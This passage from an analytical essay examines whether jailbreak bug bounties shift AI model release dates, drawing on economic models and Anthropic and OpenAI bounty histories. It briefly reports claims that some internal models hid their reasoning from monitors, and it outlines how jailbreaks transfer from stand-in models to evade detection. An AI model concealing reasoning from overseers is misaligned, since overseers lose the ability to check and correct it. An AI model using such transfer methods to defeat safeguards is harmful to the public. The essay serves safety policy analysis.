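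*w* probably varies a lot between jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix and require a new kind of defence. *w* may be close to zero for a technique that a small adjustment blocks, and is likely to be largest for the novel universal jailbreaks that earn the biggest rewards. A company can therefore rely on a bounty to deal with many ordinary jailbreaks after launch, but not the worst ones.

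Gal-Or and colleagues add a similar cost for slow patching, which a vendor can reduce by working faster. Patching faster doesn't help with rewordings of a jailbreak that the finished fix fails to block. The company has to keep finding those, which is a reason to keep the bounty open after each repair.

### Hosted fixes and portable jailbreaks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who patch them. Defenders have to wait for users to install each patch, and attackers can identify the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

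A developer that hosts its own model largely avoids both problems, since nobody has to install a new classifier and attackers never receive a copy to compare with the old one. Attackers can still probe the classifier with prompts, but this takes effort and may draw attention. The developer can also partly reverse a bad launch by sending prompts on risky subjects to a weaker model or taking the product offline. This makes a flaw left in a hosted model easier to deal with after release, which strengthens the incentive to release early.

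Open-weight developers have none of these advantages, so the earlier-release result barely applies to jailbreaks in their models, but it may apply to their hosted products.

Jailbreaks also transfer between models, which is a disadvantage for the company. A flaw in the Pixel lock screen, by contrast, is no use against an iPhone. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that jailbreak prompts transfer from one language model to another, including from open models to closed ones. In one example, a prompt optimised against a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million.

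Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak was more likely to carry over to a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented text in similar ways. They also trained a model on a target's answers to harmless questions, and attacks developed on that model then worked better on the target.

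An attacker could use such a method to search in private, where no company can monitor the attempts or close the account, and could start on an older model before the new one comes out. In the bounty model, the race begins at release and everyone has to search the vendor's product. If attackers have already prepared jailbreaks, a bounty that opens on launch day starts late. But a stand-in doesn't include the target's separate classifiers, so a prompt that jailbreaks the underlying model may still fail against the full product.

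Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, one company's bounty can also protect its competitors. If a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on four models, all four developers could block it, but only one has paid. Each company therefore has some reason to let the others pay, and together they will probably offer too little. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would help, because all the companies would fund its rewards.

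### Who bears the loss?

The amount a vendor loses from a breach affects how long it tests and how much it offers hackers. With ordinary software, many of the people harmed are customers, so the vendor has a commercial reason to care about them.

The victims of a dangerous jailbreak usually aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They might sue, but they would have to discover that the model contributed to the harm and then show that the company was responsible. The company may suffer some damage to its reputation, but the total harm could be many times larger.

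In the original example, a severe flaw costs 30 when an attacker exploits it. Suppose that the company bears only half of this and the public bears the rest:

| | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears half |
|---|---|---|
| Best bounty | 3.4 | 0 |
| Release with a programme (week) | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Residual risk | 49% | 59% |
| Overall chance that an attacker finds the flaw first | 29.8% | 39.9% |

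A company that bears half the loss tests for about four weeks less and pays hackers nothing, though it still benefits from a programme whose rules stop hackers from disclosing what they find. These choices make financial sense for the company, because either a larger bounty or a longer delay would lose it money.

In this case, comparing the company's release date with the one the public would want matters more than comparing it with that of a company with no bounty. Without a bounty programme, the half-liable company would release at about week 8.7, less than half a week later than with one. Making it bear the whole loss would instead delay the launch by almost four weeks.

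Gal-Or and colleagues call their analysis "firm-centric" and suggest that later work should count what users lose while a flaw remains secret. For jailbreaks, that work would also need to count harm to people who never use the product, because a bounty could leave the company better off while making the launch more dangerous for them.

Entry rules raise the same problem. Oyama and colleagues found that obstacles to joining a bounty, which deter ethical hackers but not attackers, do the most harm to vendors with the largest breach losses. This result applies when the vendor doesn't adjust its bounty to compensate. An AI company that counts only part of the harm from a jailbreak will probably see too little reason to relax its NDA or application process, because most of the benefit of another skilled searcher goes to other people.

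Liability would help by making the company bear more of the harm. If the breach loss in the example rises from 30 to 45, a company with a bounty waits until about week 14.2 to release and offers a payment of 9.4. A penalty for bad publicity delays a company without a bounty, but a company that can reliably buy silence avoids the penalty and still releases at week 12.2. Regulators who want more testing should therefore tie penalties to actual harm or to poor safeguards. Punishing a company whenever someone reveals a jailbreak may mainly encourage it to write stricter NDAs.

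### When a model must pass a test before release

The vendor in the economic model can release on any day, but a frontier AI company may first have to meet a safety standard it set itself or satisfy a government. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, says that the company won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

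A strict standard can prevent a bounty that begins after release from changing the release date. Suppose the company in the original example may not launch until the residual risk has fallen to 40%, which happens at about week 16.2. Without the standard, it would have released at week 12.2 with a bounty or 13.3 without one. Both dates are now too early, so it releases at week 16.2 in either case. The bounty may still help to catch flaws after that.

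A bounty that runs before launch can change the launch date because its results count as evidence in the release decision. Suppose a rule requires testers to search for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Ten employees working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks. If a bounty adds 400 hours a week from outside testers, the company can finish in less than four weeks and release earlier without lowering its standard.

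The same outsiders may also find a jailbreak and delay the launch. The company would have to fix it and, under a strict rule, restart the 3,000-hour count, since the full test should apply to the repaired system. Even quite good safeguards could fail such a test. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, the chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one is only about 5%. If it takes 10,000 hours on average, the chance is still only 74%.

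Anthropic used bounty results as evidence in this way in May 2025. Its policy required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report arguing that its safeguards were good enough, Anthropic cited its bounty and other red teaming, which had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks. It said it had effective fixes available for all of them. It also counted the bounty as a safeguard, because outsiders would keep testing the classifiers after release.

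Applying that standard took much more judgment than counting 3,000 hours of searching. Anthropic said it was hard to set a precise target and interpreted the policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. The difficulty is understandable, since nobody has reliable figures for how often people misuse AI to make weapons. But without a precise target, the company has to decide for itself whether a newly discovered jailbreak is bad enough to delay a launch. Under commercial pressure, it could readily accept favourable bounty results and explain away the others.

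Standards can also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The company replaced that policy with a substantially different one in February 2026. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy had "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that Anthropic could simply release things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has chapters on risk reports and external review.

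Without a fixed gate, bounty results become one consideration among several and the company's ordinary incentives matter more, which brings the situation closer to the original model. Still, Anthropic tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours under the newer policy, so a company can hold itself to a demanding standard without a formal rule. Anthropic also credited its earlier policy with making it develop stronger safeguards, citing the 2025 deployment standard as its example. If that is right, the standard made the company build a defence it didn't yet have, which a bounty can't easily do.

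A bounty can't speed up a launch if something else is causing the delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed better monitoring and more secure research systems after a security incident and signs that an upcoming model was unusually good at hacking. Jailbreak reports would not have solved those problems.

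A developer can also release a model in stages. Landolt and colleagues find that a developer does best by giving a model with strong hacking abilities to defenders first, so that they can patch their software while attackers still have the previous generation. Giving both sides the model at once helps defenders less because attackers need fewer steps to do damage. These numbers are uncertain because the estimates of what each model can do came from a panel of language models.

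In a staged release, the date that matters for jailbreaks is when the public gets access. A bounty for trusted early users could test the safeguards before then. But the developer in this model cares about the defenders' losses as well as the cost of delay, and a company that cared only about revenue would have much less reason to wait unless its early users paid well or a government required the delay.

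### Code defects and prompt injection

The original model fits ordinary code defects in AI products well. A bug like the one in Meta's chatbot puts the company's own users at risk, and *w* is close to zero once the company repairs it, although a backlog of reports can delay the repair.

A code bounty may therefore encourage an AI company to release a new app or feature a little sooner, but it should have much less influence on when the company releases the underlying model. If a model is ready but its safeguards aren't, the company still needs to wait, even if its databases are better protected against leaks. The exception is when a product's code is the last thing holding up a launch.

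Prompt injection falls between code defects and jailbreaks, and two of its features fit the model. The victim is usually a customer, who may cancel a subscription or demand compensation, so the company bears much more of the loss than it does for a jailbreak. An attack that sends someone's money or files to a stranger is also likely to be discovered.

The repair depends on where the fault is. If a permission check is faulty, *w* is small, and the company has some reason to rely on outside reports after launch. If the model itself followed an instruction it should have ignored, *w* is larger, because other wordings will still work after retraining.

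If a company gives a new agent few permissions at first, prompt injections can do little damage, so the company can safely release the agent early and learn from a bounty. If it instead lets the agent spend money and send messages from the first day, it depends on the model resisting every attack, and both the bounty and the early release make less sense.

### When the result holds, weakens or reverses

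The result should hold for jailbreaks when a company hosts its own model, can block most reported techniques within days, and would lose a lot of business by delaying release. The company must also bear enough of the harm to care about leftover jailbreaks, and it must be able to pay the people most likely to find them and keep those people quiet. Narrow jailbreaks in a commercial chatbot may meet these conditions. The effect would probably be modest, since even in the original example a complete fix moved the release date by only about a week.

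The earlier-release result weakens as each condition fails. A bounty is less valuable if a reported jailbreak keeps working in other forms, and someone who finds a jailbreak outside the programme can still publish it. If more testing would hardly help, the company releases early even without a bounty, so adding one changes the release date little. Several of these problems arise together for universal jailbreaks that could help with mass-casualty weapons, so the economic model gives little reason to expect a bounty to bring the release forward. The larger danger is that the company bears too little of the loss and so tests too little, with or without a bounty.

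A bounty can delay release if it runs before launch and finds a jailbreak that the company's standard or the government doesn't allow. A bounty that runs after launch can also delay release if receiving a report costs the company more than an unreported discovery would. For example, a confirmed report might oblige the company to inform officials who could order a recall, or create a record that someone could use in court. If each report costs 30% of the breach loss in the original example, while early publication without a programme costs 20%, the company releases at about week 13.6 instead of 13.3. No company would choose such a programme for profit alone, but its own safety policy or the law might require one.

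## Have bounties changed when AI companies release models?

Gal-Or and colleagues predict that a bounty brings a software release forward, but no published study appears to have checked this against real release dates. For AI models, the best evidence comes from the companies' own announcements and safety documents. Bounty results were clearly part of the case for releasing one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. No bounty result is known to have delayed a launch or brought one forward.

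### What researchers have measured

The literature review in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* covers studies of what bounties cost, how rewards relate to the severity of a flaw, how participants behave and how programmes compete. It doesn't describe any of these studies as measuring whether a vendor ships sooner.

Two other studies use large sets of real reports. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) found that private programmes on Bugcrowd performed better than public ones. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) examined whether outsiders find different flaws from internal teams in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its comparisons included the release channels in which the flaws appeared. That could show at what stage outsiders are most useful, but not whether Google would have released a version later without them.

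Even a study of release dates would have trouble isolating the effect of a bounty. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* has the same problem in its comparison of major breaches in 2019 with those during the COVID-19 outbreak. Breaches fell from nine to eight at companies with bounties and rose from 71 to 97 at companies without them. Bounties may explain the difference, or companies that adopt them may also take more care over security in other ways.

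*Optimal Launch Timing of Bug Bounty Programs for Software Products* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also uses a theoretical model, in this case to work out when a company should open a bounty. In the model, a company that sells perpetual licences, for which customers pay once, should either open the bounty on the day it releases the software or not have one. A company that sells subscriptions may do better to open the bounty later, provided that failures don't cost it much and the bounty greatly increases users' trust. A company that gets better at fixing bugs should sometimes drop the bounty.

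AI companies sell subscriptions, and OpenAI has usually opened its biology bounties after launch, so its behaviour looks like the delayed strategy. But a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon is a minor failure only in terms of the company's own loss, which may be a small part of the total harm.

In another theoretical paper, *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement* (2023), Zhou, Ma and Feng examined marketplaces where one company runs the platform and others sell software on it. They found that a bounty can make the software less reliable overall under certain conditions. This somewhat supports the worry that bounties replace a vendor's own work, but it isn't evidence that any vendor has released software early.

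### When the bounties opened

The table compares the dates of the main jailbreak programmes with the dates of the models they protect. It includes Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, which doesn't pay, and three models released since September 2026.

| Model or safeguard | Released | Programme | Timing of the outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers | Never sold | Opened August 2024 | Before deployment |
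| Updated prototype | Never sold in that form | 3 to 10 February 2025 | Before deployment |
| Classifiers for Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | May 2025, ending on 18 May | Before launch |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Ongoing from 22 May 2025 | From launch day |
| ChatGPT agent | By 17 July 2025 | Testing from 29 July 2025 | After launch |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | After launch |
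| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Testing from 28 April to 27 July 2026 | After launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Unpaid cyber channel announced on 30 June 2026 | After launch |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview 26 June 2026; general release 9 July | Opened 9 July 2026 | After the preview, from the day of general release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | OpenAI's biology programme, ongoing since July 2026 | Unclear |
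| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | Google's AI bounty, open since October 2025 | Already open, but excludes jailbreaks |

OpenAI has opened four biology bounties for named models, and each began after some customers already had the model. The company had already deployed ChatGPT agent when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications on 17 July, and testing began 12 days later. GPT‑5 came out in August, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) gave 16 September as the start of testing. For GPT-5.5, applications opened on 23 April, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that testing began five days later.

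The gaps between releases and bounties in 2025 suggest that OpenAI wasn't relying much on paid outsiders to catch what its own testers had missed. If it had been, it would have wanted them to start on release day. The gap had disappeared by GPT-5.6, perhaps because OpenAI had come to rely more on the bounty or because it had become quicker at setting one up.

OpenAI also made GPT-5.6 generally available while the GPT-5.5 bounty still had 18 days to run. Jailbreaks often work on more than one model, so OpenAI could have used any reported by then to strengthen GPT-5.6. A bounty that opens after a model's launch can therefore help test the next model before its release.

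Opening dates are less informative when a bounty programme is ongoing. When OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent in July 2026, it said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore be added to the programme without a public opening date to compare with its release date. Anthropic's biology bounty has been ongoing since May 2025, so the same could be true of its newer models.

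### Anthropic's bounty before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 bounty is the clearest case of a company paying outsiders to attack safeguards just before a launch. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold at which a model can give people with basic scientific training significant help with weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some related tasks, and the company expected a future model to come near the threshold soon.

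After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model under a stronger standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to be ready before ASL-3 protection became necessary and to start learning how to improve it.

As one test of its new safeguards, Anthropic (2025) ran a bounty with HackerOne's help, inviting researchers to attack updated classifiers that it hadn't yet deployed publicly. The classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so outsiders could test them without seeing the new model. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It began with participants from its 2024 bounty and also took applications from others, but kept the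 programme invitation-only so that it could give participants prompt feedback.

Testing ended on Sunday 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic released Opus 4, and it moved the participants to a new bounty on that model. Its safeguards report described a few potentially effective jailbreaks, but the company didn't say how many came from the bounty. Most of the jailbreaks produced answers much worse than an unguarded model's, though Anthropic acknowledged that this varied.

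Four days left little time to fix a serious flaw. Anthropic estimated that it could retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it might take days. That would probably have been fast enough for an ordinary jailbreak reported on the last day. A jailbreak that required a new kind of defence could have taken weeks or months to fix. Anthropic would then have had to delay the launch, release the model with a known weakness, or argue that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger standard.

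Such a tight schedule suggests Anthropic already expected to launch in late May unless the bounty revealed something very serious. The timing doesn't prove the bounty was a formality. Anthropic ran other tests at the same time, and it could have seen early reports well before 18 May.

### Do bounty results count towards a launch decision?

Anthropic used bounty results as evidence in several ways in its report on the Opus 4 safeguards. For example, before release it tested the new classifiers on successful attacks from its 2024 bounty. The 2024 prototype blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new system blocked 98.3%. This was some evidence that making the classifiers smaller and more lenient hadn't lost much security, though attackers in 2025 could try attacks nobody had thought of in 2024.

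Anthropic also used attacks from the earlier testing to estimate how quickly it could repair a flaw. It split about 16,000 prompts by date, retrained a classifier on variations of the first half and tested it on the second. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The share of harmless questions the classifier blocked on one biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The safety standard had seven criteria, and Anthropic listed the bounty as helping to meet four of them:

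- having several layers of defence
- red teaming
- monitoring the safeguards after launch
- protecting the model on other companies' platforms

The policy behind the standard also gave "monitoring responses to jailbreak bounties" as an example of how to check that safeguards were still working. Bounty results therefore counted as relevant evidence, but the policy didn't require a bounty or specify what result would stop a launch.

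Anthropic's argument also covered jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The company expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten, which is about 73 days a year at the upper end. It considered this acceptable because it expected to notice each jailbreak and fix it quickly, and because most of them would make the model less useful.

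Anthropic reasoned similarly about attackers who search for jailbreaks themselves. To get sustained help with a weapon, an attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before the bounty participants and everyone else looking for one. This closely resembles the race in the economic model. The more Anthropic trusted friendly searchers to find a flaw first, the less it had to worry about flaws that remained at release.

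The company recognised that this depended on paying enough. Its top reward was by then $26,000, and it estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. It planned to watch for black-market sales and count its active testers, and said it might raise the rewards if jailbreaks proved worth more elsewhere.

All this is good evidence that the bounty made the launch easier to justify, but weaker evidence that it changed the date. Anthropic also relied on monitoring, outside investigators and its own red teaming, and it says government institutes in the US and UK tested several versions of the classifiers on Opus 4 before deployment. Without the bounty, the company might have launched on the same day with a slightly weaker justification.

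Anthropic's 2024 prototype withstood its bounty but was too strict to sell. Anthropic then spent months making the classifiers cheaper to run and more lenient, and this work probably affected the launch date much more than the bounty did.

OpenAI gives its bounty a smaller role. It said in GPT-5.5's system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, that the bounty was meant to find out whether a universal jailbreak could defeat the biological safeguards "after deployment", so that it could learn from any such jailbreaks and fix them quickly. The results couldn't have contributed to the launch decision because testing hadn't begun by then.

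OpenAI relied on other tests before the launch. Expert attackers had got GPT-5.5 itself to give dangerous biological answers, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases, and the final safeguards blocked all the jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model's abilities from 2 to 9 April with the biological filters turned off. It didn't systematically test for jailbreaks and remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards. The bounty addressed that uncertainty. It opened less than three weeks after SecureBio's tests ended, when the model was already on sale.

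For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms access from 3 June 2026, more than a month before general release. The firms could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the model's answers, which an ordinary attacker can't see. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. It also describes a jailbreak, found by OpenAI's own automated search, that initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks but on none after further work on the safeguards.

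These firms did much the same work as bounty hunters, but under contract and before release. If a company can hire skilled attackers this way, a public bounty may add little to the launch decision, even if outside attacks matter a great deal to that decision.

### What the companies say sets the date

Capability thresholds determine how much work a company has to do before a launch. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, so both had to meet the release standard in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed its stronger safety standard, and noted that determining this takes longer as a model approaches a threshold. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could release the model while still working out whether they were necessary.

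Governments can also affect when a model is released. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. General release followed 13 days later. In a separate announcement, OpenAI attributed the phased release to the model's greater abilities and to doubts about whether benchmarks could capture every way people might use it. Both explanations may be true, since the same doubts could have prompted the government's request, but neither involves a bounty.

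Tests by government institutes don't necessarily delay a launch, even when they find jailbreaks. Before GPT-5.5 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response and released the model, although a configuration problem had prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 even though the institute expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported.

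These decisions may have been reasonable, because a company that waited for a model with no jailbreaks might never release one. But they suggest that OpenAI would not have held back either model over a jailbreak found through a bounty, unless the jailbreak was much worse or much harder to fix.

A launch date can also limit the time available for testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week and finished two weeks before release, and Anthropic ended its May 2025 bounty four days before Opus 4 came out. But the published dates would be the same if the companies had set the length of each test first and held the launch until it ended.

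Competition is harder to document. Companies write system cards to explain a model's risks, so the cards are poor evidence of commercial motives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that staff who understood the dangers of releasing their companies' strongest models feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. This is evidence of pressure to release, though the sources are unnamed and were describing what they feared might happen.

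Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

These employees said the models were hard to contain in internal tests and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. A jailbreak bounty tests whether a user can get a model to break its developer's rules. It can't show that a model will follow those rules when nobody is trying to jailbreak it, so even an excellent result wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release such a model.

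An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. If safety concerns hold back the next generation of models, the cause will probably be doubts about whether they can be controlled, and a bounty can do little to resolve those doubts.

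### Why the dates fit several explanations

The companies' behaviour fits at least three explanations, one of which is that bounties allow earlier releases. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4 supports this, because the company accepted that some jailbreaks would remain and relied partly on the bounty to find them. But the classifiers did most to make the launch possible. The bounty helped to show that the classifiers worked and gave Anthropic a way to keep testing them.

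Another explanation is that companies first decide to release a model and then add a bounty. This is the best explanation for OpenAI's programmes up to GPT-5.5, for which paid testing started days or weeks after launch. It may also partly apply to Anthropic, which chose its safeguards for Opus 4 before opening the May bounty.

Companies may also use bounties to reassure the public. Feng and colleagues list user trust among the main benefits of bounties, and outside critics give companies credit for having them. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute looked specifically for bounties on universal jailbreaks and noted that OpenAI had offered researchers early access to its models without announcing any payments. OpenAI opened its first biology bounty the same month, though there is no evidence that the comparison prompted it.

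Companies must run bounties for more than reassurance. Anthropic reused attacks from its bounty to test and retrain its classifiers, which it wouldn't have needed to do for publicity. A company that mainly wanted to impress outsiders would also presumably publish more results, but OpenAI's NDA covers everything participants find.

The order of events can't show which explanation is right. In the economic model, a company chooses its release date and its bounty together, so the theory predicts a bounty that opens on launch day or soon after. But a company that added a bounty as an afterthought or for publicity would likely open it then too. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the company was planning when it chose the date.

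Comparing models with and without bounties could also give the wrong answer, because companies tend to open jailbreak bounties for their most dangerous models, which also need the most testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous model needs ten weeks of testing and a bounty shortens this to nine, while an ordinary model with no bounty needs four. Comparing the two would suggest that bounties delay releases by five weeks, even though the bounty shortened testing by a week.

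The effect may also be too small to notice. It was just over a week in the earlier numerical example, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 alone lasted longer than that.
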